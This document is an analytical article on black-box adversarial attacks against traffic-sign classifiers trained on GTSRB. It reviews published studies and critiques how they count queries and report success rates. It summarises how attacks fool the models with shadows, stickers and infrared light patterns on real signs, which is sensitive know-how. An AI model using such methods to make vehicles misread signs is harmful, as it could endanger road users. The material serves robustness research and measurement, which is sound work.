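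TensorFlow's copy comes from a 2017 competition that combined ten datasets and resized every image so that its shorter side is 72 pixels. Its training and validation sets add up to the official 39,209 images, but neither size matches a whole number of tracks, even allowing for the missing image, so at least one sign must have images in both sets. If the organisers divided the images at random, nearly every track is split, and validation accuracy will overstate accuracy on new signs.

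All four versions use the final test set, so researchers can attack the same photographs whichever version they choose, but their victim models will differ. The official training set has 47% more images than the first-round set and covers 1,307 physical signs instead of 888. An attack may therefore need fewer queries in one paper than in another because its victim model had less training data.

The version also affects what data is available to an attacker. If the victim model was trained on the 26,640 images, an attacker can train a surrogate on the remaining 12,569, which show signs that are not in the victim's training data. If the victim was trained on all 39,209, a surrogate trained on any of those images shares training data with the victim, which usually makes a transfer attack easier.

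The most damaging mistake would be to train a victim model on the full training set and attack the first-round test set, because the model would have trained on every image under attack. Published descriptions make it easy to confuse the sets. Cireşan and colleagues give the first-round set sizes alongside their final-round error rate of 0.54%, and readers can't tell from the rate which test set was used, because 68 errors round to 0.54% on either one. Papers that use GTSRB should therefore state the number of training and test images, where they came from and how they were resized.

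### Convenience and relevance

*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) lists 19 attack studies. By a count of its table, 13 use GTSRB and 5 use LISA, a dataset of US signs. Some of the reasons for GTSRB's popularity are about convenience and would apply whatever the images showed, while others are about relevance and depend on the images showing traffic signs.

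The dataset is free and small. TensorFlow's copy is 81 MiB, compared with 5.24 GiB for ImageNet in the same collection with images of similar size. Training an accurate classifier also no longer takes much computing power. The committee of networks that won the 2011 competition needed 37 hours of training on four graphics cards. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) reached 99.43% accuracy with a single network of about 860,000 parameters, and 98.13% with an even smaller one.

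Small models also process queries quickly. In the 2024 tests, ResNet-18 took about 0.025 milliseconds per image. At that speed, an attack on 1,000 images with 10,000 queries per image would take about four minutes of model time, provided the researchers process many images together.

Researchers can also use published victim models. Many attack GTSRB-CNN, a network from an influential 2017 study of stickers on signs, which lets them compare their results with earlier work. However, Pavlitska and colleagues found in 2024 tests that such standard models were significantly easier to attack than general-purpose networks, so an attack that works well on them may do much worse on other models.

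GTSRB also appeals to attack researchers because it has 43 classes, compared with 10 in CIFAR-10. A targeted attack can therefore aim for any of 42 wrong labels instead of 9, including very similar ones such as another speed limit. GTSRB images are still easier to classify, because signs have standard designs and fill most of the image, while two CIFAR-10 photographs of birds can look completely different. Cireşan and colleagues used the same general method on both datasets and had an error rate of 0.54% on GTSRB and 11.21% on CIFAR-10.

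Traffic signs are relevant to attack research mainly because a car that misreads one could hurt someone. Pavlitska and colleagues write in their 2023 survey that other sensors, such as laser scanners, cannot correct the error because only a camera can read a sign. A map with stored speed limits could catch some errors, however. Attackers can also print an altered sign or put stickers on a real one, so researchers can test attacks on physical signs.

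These are good reasons to study traffic signs, but they apply to every sign dataset. GTSRB contains only cropped signs, so researchers can use it to test whether a system names a sign correctly but not whether it finds the sign in a street scene. They can test both steps with TT100K, a Chinese dataset from 2016 that has 221 classes and full street images. Researchers who cared only about relevance would often have reason to prefer TT100K. GTSRB stands out mostly for its convenience, partly because many earlier studies used it.

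### GTSRB beside CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LISA

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Average images per class | Common input size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 51,839 | 43 | 1,206 | 32×32 or 48×48 |
| LISA, usual version | 6,834 | 16 | 427 | 32×32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | 6,000 | 32×32 |
| ImageNet | about 1.3 million | 1,000 | about 1,300 | 224×224 |

LISA is the closest alternative, since it also comes from cameras in moving cars. The original dataset has 47 classes, but some are so rare that researchers often keep only the 16 most common, as *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) notes. GTSRB is much larger than this reduced version and has more classes.

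Researchers disagree about whether LISA or GTSRB is harder. *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) describes LISA as more challenging and closer to real driving, with more variation within each class, and groups GTSRB with "synthetic or standardized datasets". But GTSRB also comes from real driving video, with blur, poor light and partly hidden signs. All eight networks tested by Pavlitska and colleagues in 2024 were more accurate on LISA (99.3% to 99.9%) than on GTSRB (96.1% to 99.4%). Those tests used the 16-class version of LISA, as most attack papers do. The results suggest that this version is easier than GTSRB, but they don't show whether the full LISA dataset is.

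Research on query efficiency still usually uses CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The 2026 paper *GRAPE* tests its search method on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, also from 2026, Tariolle and Yger test SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits on five ImageNet classifiers. A researcher who measures queries only on GTSRB therefore has far fewer published results to compare with, and would need to rerun the standard attacks on the same victim model.

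## Black-box attack studies that used GTSRB

Many papers attack GTSRB classifiers, but few count queries in a way that allows comparison. The five studies from 2016 to 2022 described first are now mainly of historical interest, but they still matter because later work on traffic signs cites them and often copies their victim models and measures.

### Attacks through a surrogate model

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues trained a victim model on 35,000 GTSRB images, resized to 32 by 32 pixels. They built three surrogates with the doubling procedure described earlier, starting from the first 500 or the first 1,000 images of the test set. They then altered test images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel value by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the surrogate's error. At ε = 0.3, the victim model misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered images,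 depending on the surrogate.

The paper calls this share "transferability" and uses "success rate" for the share that fooled the surrogate, which was above 98.98%. Copying the success rate into a table of attacks would overstate the result by about 30 percentage points.

With the 32,000 set-up queries calculated earlier, an attacker who alters all 10,000 test images uses an average of 4.2 queries per image, or about 6 per misclassified image. With the 64,000 set-up queries, the averages are 7.4 and about 11.

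The surrogate that started from 500 images was less accurate than the other two (60.12% against 71.42%), but its images fooled the victim model at least as often. Half the set-up queries were therefore enough in this test, although that surrogate also had a different architecture.

The size of the change is harder to judge, because Papernot and colleagues divided the images by their standard deviation before training and do not say whether ε applies before or after that step. On the ordinary scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.3 would be about 76 colour levels, nearly ten times the limit of 8/255 that many later studies use.

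Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, used the same doubling method to train a surrogate for a GTSRB victim model with 95.83% accuracy. Their attacks change a few values completely instead of changing every value slightly. They tested ten variants on 1,000 images, altering 1% to 5% of each image's 3,072 values (about 31 to 154).

| Values changed | Best variant, victim model fooled | Same variant, surrogate fooled | Worst variant, victim model fooled |
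|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 80.1% | 31.8% |
| 5% | 77.9% | 99.9% | 68.4% |

Combey and colleagues kept changing pixel values after the surrogate's label had flipped, because images that only just fool the surrogate often fail on the victim model. They describe the number of victim queries only as "limited", so it is unclear whether their surrogate took fewer queries to train than the 2016 ones.

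### Shadows on signs

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) designed a score-based attack that darkens a triangular part of the sign. The attacker uses particle swarm optimisation to search for the six coordinates of the triangle's corners. A group of candidate triangles moves around the sign, each pulled towards the best position it has found and the best the group has found. The search stops when the label changes, and the attacker can run it up to five times.

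The victim model, GTSRB-CNN, had 99.00% accuracy. The attack multiplied the image's lightness inside the triangle by a coefficient k, so a higher k means a fainter shadow. The main results use k = 0.43, the average for real shadows in another dataset.

| Victim model | k | Success rate | Mean queries over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 0.20 | 97.37% | 98.3 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 0.43 | 90.47% | 126.8 |
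| GTSRB-CNN | 0.70 | 66.73% | 343.4 |
| GTSRB-CNN retrained with random shadows | 0.43 | 74.43% | 464.5 |

Before the test, Zhong and colleagues removed every image whose sign had an average lightness below 120, because shadows are hard to see on dark signs. This is reasonable for studying shadows, but the 90.47% applies only to well-lit signs. GTSRB contains many dark images, and the description of the dataset does not include the number removed.

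The success rate also appears to include images that the victim model already misclassified. Correcting for them would lower the rate only to about 90.4%, because the model is very accurate.

The mean of 126.8 queries excludes failed attacks, and their queries cannot be added because the paper gives no query budget. If each failed attack used 1,000 queries, the average would be about 232 queries per success, and with 5,000 it would be about 653. It is also unclear whether the mean includes queries from failed starts when a later start on the same image succeeded.

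For attacks on physical signs, Zhong and colleagues averaged the victim model's scores over the shadowed image and ten randomly altered copies, so that the shadow would also work at other distances and angles. Each candidate triangle therefore takes 11 queries instead of one, and the figure of 126.8 queries applies only to digital images. The team's filmed tests used US signs.

### RED-Attack and the number of classes

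*RED-Attack* (2019) presents a decision-based attack for attackers who can make only about 1,000 queries. The attack starts with the original image and an image from another class, and repeatedly halves the gap between them until it finds an image close to the decision boundary. It then changes some random pixels and checks whether this brings the image closer to the original. If so, it moves further in that direction, and otherwise it moves in the opposite direction. In the paper's pseudocode, only the halving uses queries, because the attacker can calculate distances locally.

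With a limit of 1,000 queries, the attack reduced the squared L2 distance from the original image by an average of 96.1% compared with Boundary Attack. For a single image, a 96.1% reduction in squared distance equals a reduction of about 80% in L2 distance. According to the paper, Boundary Attack finds better images when the limit is 100,000 queries, so the ranking depends on the query limit.

For GTSRB, *RED-Attack* plots squared distance against queries for individual images and gives no success rate at a fixed distance. In these plots, the attack converges much faster than on CIFAR-10, which the paper attributes to GTSRB's larger number of classes (43 compared with 10).

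The idea is plausible for untargeted attacks, because more classes give an attacker more wrong labels to reach. Suppose each wrong class independently has a 5% chance of being within reach from an image. The chance that at least one is within reach is 37% with nine wrong classes and 88% with 42. But real classes are not independent. For a "speed limit 50" sign, adding a "speed limit 60" class could help the attacker a lot, while adding a "yield" class might not help at all.

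Results from other studies are mixed on whether attacks are easier when a dataset has more classes. Gupta and colleagues tested three patch attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of similar small photographs. STROKE needed 18% fewer queries on CIFAR-100, IMPACT 36% fewer and Patch-RS 37% fewer. But at all 12 shadow strengths, the shadow attack by Zhong and colleagues succeeded more often on LISA, which has 16 classes, than on GTSRB. In both comparisons the victim models also differed, so neither shows the effect of the number of classes alone.

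*RED-Attack* has the same problem, because its two datasets differ in several other ways that could explain the faster convergence:

- Contrast: many GTSRB images are dark. Halving the contrast of two images reduces the squared distance between them to a quarter, so the attack may simply start closer to its goal.
- Layout: signs are centred and have standard shapes. Two round signs differ less than a bird and a truck, which also shortens the starting distance.
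- Victim model: the two networks had different architectures and very different accuracies, 95.2% on GTSRB and 70% on CIFAR-10.
- Choice of images: the plots cover a handful of images, and the difficulty of individual images varies widely.
- Meaning of convergence: a curve can flatten early because the attack is stuck, even if a closer adversarial example exists.

Accuracy alone probably does not explain the result. If a classifier is wrong on 30% of images, many of the rest are likely to be close to a decision boundary, which should make CIFAR-10 the easier dataset to attack.

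Researchers could measure part of the effect of having more classes by merging the labels of a 43-class victim model into ten groups, so that confusing two speed limits no longer counts as an error. Any image that fools the merged version also fools the original, so merging can only move the nearest boundary further away. Because the images and the network stay the same, the extra queries needed to fool the merged version would show how much the finer labels had helped the attacker. The explanation in *RED-Attack* remains a guess until someone runs such a test.

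### The modified SimBA

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2021), which presents M-SimBA, is the study closest to the question of query efficiency on GTSRB. SimBA keeps a step if it lowers the probability of the true class. M-SimBA changes only this rule, keeping a step if it raises the probability of the "most confused class", the wrong class with the highest probability.

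The two rules can disagree, as these invented steps from the earlier stop sign show.

| | Stop | Yield | All others together | SimBA | M-SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Step 1 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.06 | keep | drop |
| Step 2 | 0.90 | 0.085 | 0.015 | drop | keep |
| Step 3 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 | keep | keep |

All three steps reduce the margin between "stop" and "yield", which has to reach zero before the label changes to "yield". Each rule rejects one of these steps, while an attack guided by the margin would keep all three. So it is not obvious in advance whether M-SimBA will beat SimBA, and a third rule that follows the margin might beat both.

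The victim model was a two-layer convolutional network with 96% accuracy, about the same as the random forest and the linear classifier on GTSRB's old leaderboard. It took images of 150 by 150 pixels, or 67,500 values, 22 times as many as a 32-by-32 image. Most GTSRB signs are much smaller than 150 pixels, so the attack can add detail finer than anything the camera recorded. Iteration counts from this network may not apply to the 32-by-32 classifiers that most other studies attack.

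The paper compares M-SimBA with SimBA and with T-PGD, a transfer attack that uses a similar surrogate with 94% accuracy. It plots success rate against iterations, step size and number of samples.

#### Success against iterations

M-SimBA reached high success rates in fewer iterations than SimBA. But each iteration of SimBA or M-SimBA takes one or two queries to the victim model, while T-PGD's iterations take none because they are gradient steps on the surrogate. The table converts invented iteration counts into queries.

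| Attack | Iterations | Victim queries per iteration | Total victim queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-PGD | 300 | 0 | 1, to try the final image |
| SimBA | 300 | 1.4 | 421, including the first |
| M-SimBA | 250 | 1.8 | 451, including the first |

In this example, M-SimBA uses 17% fewer iterations than SimBA but 7% more queries. This can happen only if M-SimBA needs at least about half as many iterations as SimBA, because each iteration takes one or two queries. It is also fairly unlikely, because both attacks choose changes at random. Adding a change should therefore work about as often as subtracting it in either attack, and the two would then average a similar number of queries per iteration. Clearly fewer iterations are thus some evidence of fewer queries, but the paper gives no query counts, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

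The comparison with T-PGD is weaker. T-PGD's success rate hardly rises with iterations, which makes it look poor on the plot. Plotted against victim queries, it would be a single point at one query, far to the left of the other two attacks. The attackers also have different information, since the T-PGD attacker has a surrogate model and the other two have query access.

#### Success against ε

The second plot shows success falling for all three attacks as the step size ε increases, which the paper attributes to large steps overshooting. This fall would be odd if ε were a perturbation limit, because a larger limit allows every image that a smaller one does. At the larger step sizes, SimBA and M-SimBA reach the same final success rate, but SimBA takes more iterations.

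The M-SimBA paper states no limit on the total change to an image and reports no distances, so readers can't check whether the attack reached a higher success rate by changing images more.

The third plot shows success rate against the number of samples, and the text attributes M-SimBA's early lead to fast convergence. But a success rate is an average over images, so adding images should make it steadier without raising it. A trend in this plot would therefore reflect chance or the order of the images.

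#### Confidence on two example images

The paper also claims that M-SimBA is better at lowering the true-class probability and at "flattening" the probabilities of the wrong classes. It supports each claim with one example image, from class 0 for the first and class 9 for the second. Two images cannot establish a general difference, and the final confidence also depends on when each attack stopped.

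The flattening claim fits poorly with the method, because M-SimBA selects steps that raise the probability of one wrong class, which should concentrate probability there. Flattening also would not help an untargeted attack much, because the label changes only when a single wrong class overtakes the true one.

### What would show that M-SimBA saves queries

Tariolle and Yger tested a very similar idea on ImageNet with better controls. Their method runs plain SimBA briefly, then switches to raising the score of whichever wrong class scores highest. They compared it with plain SimBA on the same 100 images per victim model, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 10,000 iterations.

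| Victim model | SimBA | SimBA with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% | 78% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 85% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 90% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 52% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% |

The gain on ResNet-50 is too large to be chance, but a difference of one image on AlexNet or VGG-16 is not meaningful. Tariolle and Yger explain the gain by "class drift", in which an attack that only lowers the true class's probability spreads the freed probability over many wrong classes and keeps changing direction. The choice of wrong class strongly affects the result, since choosing one at random instead of the leading one cut SimBA's success on ResNet-50 to 14%.

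These results make M-SimBA's basic idea credible, but there are two reasons to expect a smaller benefit on GTSRB. The gains were small on easily fooled models, and M-SimBA's two-layer victim model may well be one. Tariolle and Yger also warn that drift may matter less with fewer classes than ImageNet's 1,000. The switch made no significant difference on adversarially trained models.

The switch also did not help Square Attack when that attack used its usual margin, which already tracks the leading wrong class. M-SimBA may therefore rediscover part of an advantage that Square Attack had from the start. (Tariolle and Yger count iterations too, at an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries each for SimBA, so even their study doesn't measure the exact saving in queries.)

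A test on GTSRB that could settle the question would go as follows:

1. Train a modern victim model, such as a ResNet-18, and select test images that it labels correctly.
2. Run SimBA and M-SimBA on the same images, trying the same changes in the same order, with the same step size.
3. Apply one limit to the total change and one budget, counted in queries.
4. Count every image sent to the victim model, including the first query and every failed attempt.
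5. Add a version of SimBA that keeps any step that reduces the margin, and add Square Attack as an outside baseline.
6. Repeat the runs with several random seeds, and publish the outcome and query count for each image.

The margin version is the most informative addition. It needs the same scores and almost no new code, and if it matched M-SimBA, there would be little reason to use M-SimBA. The researchers should also state whether the most confused class stays fixed or can change during the attack, which the 2021 description leaves open. On ResNet-50, fixing the class from the clean image made little difference (79% success, compared with 80% for the switch), but that test used ImageNet and a budget of 15,000 iterations.

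### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Query-based attacks tested on GTSRB seem to have become rare. The clearest recent example is *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025). The attacker prints a pattern of small squares on transparent film and shines an infrared torch through it onto a sign. A camera without an infrared filter records the pattern, which is invisible to people. In one illustrated setting, the squares lie on a 32-by-32 grid, so the attacker only has to choose which of 1,024 positions to use, instead of a new value for every pixel.

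The attack is score-based and can be targeted. Zimmer and colleagues report success rates up to 20.47% higher than those of two earlier attacks, one of which had access to the victim model's gradients, and up to 65% fewer queries. Both figures are best cases, so they do not show the typical gain.

They assume that the attacker can read the classifier's probabilities, for example through a car's debug interface. They also suggest that a car owner could watch how the dashboard displays an altered sign. A dashboard would normally show only the label, so that attacker would need a decision-based attack, which would take a different number of queries.

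Recent attacks based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work, mostly use datasets other than GTSRB. RIBA (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*) learns a separate probability distribution over possible changes for each image. After every query, it trains a very small network to predict how well a change will work, then uses that network to improve the distribution. This takes 160 local updates per query. Its reward compares the leading wrong class with the true class, so it combines the aims of M-SimBA and SimBA.

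The table shows the results on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for all 9,498 test images that the model labelled correctly, with a limit of 8/255 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries over successes | Median queries over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

Leaving out failures hardly matters here because almost every attack succeeded. It matters more for Inception-v3 on ImageNet, where SimBA succeeded on 84.8% of images with a mean of 1,567 queries. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries would raise that mean to about 2,850. Krone and colleagues also tuned all of RIBA's settings on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the model in the table, but used the suggested settings for the other attacks. GTSRB would be a good independent test because RIBA already works on 32-by-32 images and could be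 run with the same settings.

*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports its comparisons with other attacks on ImageNet, and these comparisons show the risk of copying baseline figures. Its ResNet-50 table lists Square Attack with an L2 distance of 5, an L-infinity distance of 0.05 and an average of 401 queries. The original Square Attack paper gives a mean of 73 queries for the L-infinity version on ResNet-50. The row seems to combine the limits of the L2 and L-infinity versions with the query count of the slower L2 version.

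Recent work on traffic signs does not always use GTSRB. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) name GTSRB and LISA as the usual datasets for attacks on signs, but they test their own patches, which follow the edge of the sign, on a third dataset, TSRD.

### What the GTSRB studies report

| Study | Victim model's accuracy | Limit on the change | Effect on the victim model | Victim queries | Main obstacle to comparison |
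|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | not stated with the test | ε = 0.3, scale unclear | 64–69% of images fooled | 32,000 or 64,000 for set-up, by calculation | cost depends on the number of images attacked |
| *RED-Attack* | 95.2% | none; the attack shrinks the change | distance and similarity for example images | up to 1,000 or 100,000 | no success rate at a fixed distance |
| Combey and colleagues | 95.83% | 1–5% of values | 32–78% of images fooled | "limited" | no query total with the results |
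| *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* | 96% | step size only | success curves | iterations only | no query counts or distances |
| Zhong and colleagues | 99.00% | darkness of a triangular shadow | 90.47% of well-lit images fooled | mean of 126.8 over successes | no query budget |
| Zimmer and colleagues | depends on the test | squares of infrared light | up to 20.47% better than earlier attacks | up to 65% fewer than earlier attacks | headline gains are best cases |

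Each of these studies limits the change to the image differently, and the victim models' error rates range from 1% to almost 5%. The shadow attack's figure of 126.8 queries isn't a typical query count for GTSRB, because a dark triangle is a far larger change than an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows. SimBA's mean of 233 queries on CIFAR-10 comes from a much stricter limit and a different victim model, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which attack searches more efficiently.

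## Where GTSRB results mislead

Even if a GTSRB study counts every query correctly, its results may not hold for larger images, other signs, stronger victim models or real cars.

### Small images and query cost

Most researchers attack GTSRB images at 32 by 32 pixels. A colour image of that size has 3,072 values, while a 224-by-224 one has 150,528, or 49 times as many. An attacker who estimates a gradient by nudging each value up and down in turn needs two queries per value, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries on the small image and 301,056 on the large one.

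Few attacks search this way, and the measured gap is smaller. In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) ran targeted NES attacks on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks took a mean of 4,910 queries on CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32 images, and 24,780 on ImageNet, about five times as many.

Image size is only one possible reason for that factor of five. The two tests also attacked different networks. The ImageNet network, Inception v3, normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. The target classes were chosen at random from 999 wrong classes on ImageNet and nine on CIFAR-10. The attack settings were fixed for each classifier and could differ between the two. Both tests used an L-infinity limit of 0.05, which allows a much larger total change on a larger image.

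The factor itself is uncertain because the published means may or may not include the images on which the attack failed, four from CIFAR-10 and eight from ImageNet. Each failure could have used up to a million queries, the budget per image.

| Mean queries | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4,910 | 24,780 | 5.0 |
| Failures added, if the published means leave them out | 8,890 | 32,582 | 3.7 |
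| Successes only, if the published means include failures | 914 | 16,915 | 18.5 |

A rough calculation shows why NES need not use 49 times as many queries when images grow from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224. As Ilyas and colleagues explain, NES in effect measures the slope along a limited number of random directions. With m directions in an image of d values, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) is about √(m/d). For 50 directions, it is 0.128 at the smaller size and 0.018 at the larger, which is lower by a factor of seven.

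Under an L-infinity limit ε, however, the attack can move an L2 distance of up to ε√d, which is seven times longer on the large image. If the classifier's output changes in a straight line, then

progress ≈ steepness × √(m/d) × ε√d = steepness × ε√m

The image size cancels out, provided both classifiers are equally steep. Under a fixed L2 limit, however, the attacker needs 49 times as many directions to make the same progress on the large image. The effect of image size on the number of queries needed therefore depends on the norm as well as the attack.

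Image size can also change which attack ranks higher. An attack that tests single pixel values has 49 times as many directions to try at 224 by 224 as at 32 by 32, while one that recolours large squares can use about the same number of squares at both sizes. The two attacks could therefore need similar numbers of queries on GTSRB but very different numbers on ImageNet.

### Enlarging the images

Some researchers enlarge GTSRB images to 224 by 224 pixels so that they can use standard ImageNet networks. This gives each image 150,528 values without adding any detail. The simplest enlargement turns each pixel into a block of 7 by 7 identical pixels. A change to one value then appears 49 times, so its L2 norm grows by a factor of √49 = 7, while its L-infinity norm stays the same.

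An L2 limit of 5 on an image enlarged from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels corresponds to about 0.71 on the original. If the attack spreads its change evenly, a limit of 5 lets each value change by about 23 colour levels at 32 by 32 but only 3.3 at 224 by 224. Two GTSRB papers that use different image sizes can therefore have the same L2 limit but very different tasks.

Enlarging the signs need not increase the number of queries an attack needs, because the attacker can change whole 7-by-7 blocks of pixels, which again leaves only 3,072 values to choose. An attack that changes single pixels of the enlarged image wastes queries on detail that the original never had. A query count from enlarged signs is therefore poor evidence of how an attack would perform on detailed photographs of the same size.

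*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) contains a theorem on whether enlarging handwritten digits makes them easier to attack. If every possible classifier of the original digits can be fooled within a distance ε on some share of the images, then every possible classifier of digits enlarged by a factor of b can be fooled within bε on at least the same share, and vice versa. Enlargement alone therefore doesn't make images fundamentally easier to attack. In the paper's experiments, networks with ordinary training did become easier to fool as the digits grew, which the paper attributes to weak training. With adversarial training, the results matched the theorem.

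*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes a similar point about linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the pixel values. Many tiny changes to a big image can add up to a large effect on this sum, but the sum for the original image grows with image size at the same rate as the effect, so their ratio stays constant.

Results differ when researchers vary the resolution of real photographs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses datasets built to isolate the effect of resolution. The table gives the average mean squared error of untargeted attacks on one of them, VegSeed. The L2 distances are calculated from these errors and expressed relative to the distance at 64 pixels.

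| Image width | Mean squared error | L2 distance, relative | L2 distance if enlargement were the only effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.000667 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 0.000100 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 256 | 0.0000736 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 0.0000432 | 1.6 | 6.25 |

The total change needed grew far more slowly than expected from the increase in image size, so the change per pixel shrank by a factor of about four. Targeted attacks needed 3.8 times the mean squared error of untargeted ones at 64 pixels but only about 2.3 times at 400. Results on low-resolution signs may therefore overstate both how visible an attack has to be and how much harder a targeted attack is.

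These figures measure distance, though, and the number of queries could still rise or fall as images get larger. A nearer decision boundary takes fewer steps to reach, but a larger image gives the attacker more directions to search. No single factor converts a query count from 32-by-32 signs into one for larger images.

### 12,630 images of 421 signs

The GTSRB test set has 12,630 images but only 421 physical signs, each photographed 30 times. Images of the same sign show the same dirt, the same background and much the same lighting. If an attack fools one, it will probably fool others too, so 30 images of one sign carry less information than one image of each of 30 signs.

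Ordinary classification errors already show this clustering. Stallkamp and colleagues found that a single right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the errors made by the winning committee of networks. The committee made 68 errors in total, so at least 11 were on images of that sign. If the errors had fallen at random, a track of 30 images would have contained 0.16 errors on average. The committee failed on about half the track, where overexposure had washed out most of the sign's yellow centre.

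Attack results probably cluster as well. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied a network trained on German traffic signs to resist changes of up to 8/255. White-box attacks succeeded much more often on test images that were far from their five nearest training images, as measured in the network's internal features. Photographs of one sign are likely to be at similar distances from the training images, and so to be similarly hard to attack, although the study did not test this directly.

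The within-sign correlation ρ measures the strength of the clustering. It is 0 if images of the same sign are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same result. If an attack has a 90% success rate and ρ is 0.5, an image has a 55% chance of resisting the attack when another image of the same sign has resisted it, compared with 10% if ρ were 0.

Suppose researchers pick n = 1,000 test images at random. Each chosen image has 29 others from its sign in the test set, and on average 29 × 999 / 12,629 = 2.29 of them are also in the sample. The number of independent images that would give the same precision is

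effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ × 2.29)

With ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 2.147, or about 466. The 95% margin on a success rate of 90% is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 466), or ±2.7 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 images as independent gives ±1.9 points.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, so the table also shows other values. For the full test set, the 2.29 in the formula becomes 29.

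| Within-sign correlation | Effective size of 1,000 random images | Margin | Effective size of all 12,630 images | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | ±1.9 | 12,630 | ±0.5 |
| 0.2 | 685 | ±2.2 | 1,857 | ±1.4 |
| 0.5 | 466 | ±2.7 | 815 | ±2.1 |
| 0.8 | 353 | ±3.1 | 522 | ±2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.5, attacking the whole test set takes nearly 13 times as many runs as attacking 1,000 images but reduces the margin of error only from ±2.7 to ±2.1 points. Attacking one image of each of the 421 signs would give ±2.9 points, almost as good as 1,000 random images, with less than half the runs. These margins describe how well the result would hold for other signs of the same kind. Someone interested only in the 12,630 test images could attack them all and have no sampling error.

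Mean query counts need the same correction, using the correlation between query counts within a track. Zheng and colleagues found stable rankings across ImageNet samples, but those samples had one photograph per class and no tracks, so they are weak evidence that rankings on GTSRB would be stable.

### Resampling by sign

If researchers know which images belong to which sign, they can estimate the margin without assuming a correlation. The method is a bootstrap that draws whole signs instead of single images:

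1. Group the attack's results by physical sign.
2. Draw signs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. A sign drawn twice counts twice.
3. Calculate the success rate over all the images of the drawn signs.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

The uncertainty in a success rate depends on whether images or signs are resampled. In an extreme example, an attack is tested on ten signs with 30 images each, and it succeeds on every image of nine signs and none of the tenth, a success rate of 90%. Resampling the 300 images separately gives a standard error of 1.7 points, or a margin of about ±3.4 points. Resampling by sign raises the standard error to 9.5 points, because 35% of draws leave out the resistant sign, giving a success rate of 100%, while some others include it two or three times.

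To compare two attacks, researchers should use the same signs for both attacks in each draw and calculate the gap between the attacks' results. This keeps the benefit of pairing, because both attacks face the same easy and hard signs.

The official test set doesn't identify which images come from the same track. Researchers could try to rebuild the tracks by matching images on class, background and lighting, but this could group two similar signs on one street or split a track where the lighting changes.

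A cleaner solution is to attack the validation set, which has almost as many signs. Stallkamp and colleagues supply it both shuffled and grouped by track. The victim model must then be trained only on the basic training set, so the margins will be measured on signs it has not seen. Its accuracy may be slightly lower, and the results will not be comparable with those from papers that used the official test images.

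### What high accuracy leaves out

GTSRB classifiers have had near-perfect accuracy for years. Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues write in *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images* that one might regard sign classification as solved, provided another system has already located the sign perfectly. High accuracy is convenient for attack research because few images are misclassified before the attack starts, but it is weak evidence of how easy a model is to fool.

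Ji and colleagues trained four victim models on Chinese traffic signs and attacked them with patches along the edges of the signs. The table gives each model's accuracy and the highest success rate of the white-box attack.

| Victim model | Accuracy | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.40% | 89.23% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 98.39% | 84.09% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.09% | 80.08% |
| MobileNetV3 | 96.84% | 91.95% |

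Among the three most accurate models, the attack worked best on the most accurate one. The 265 attacked images came from both the training and validation sets, so the victim models may have trained on some of them.

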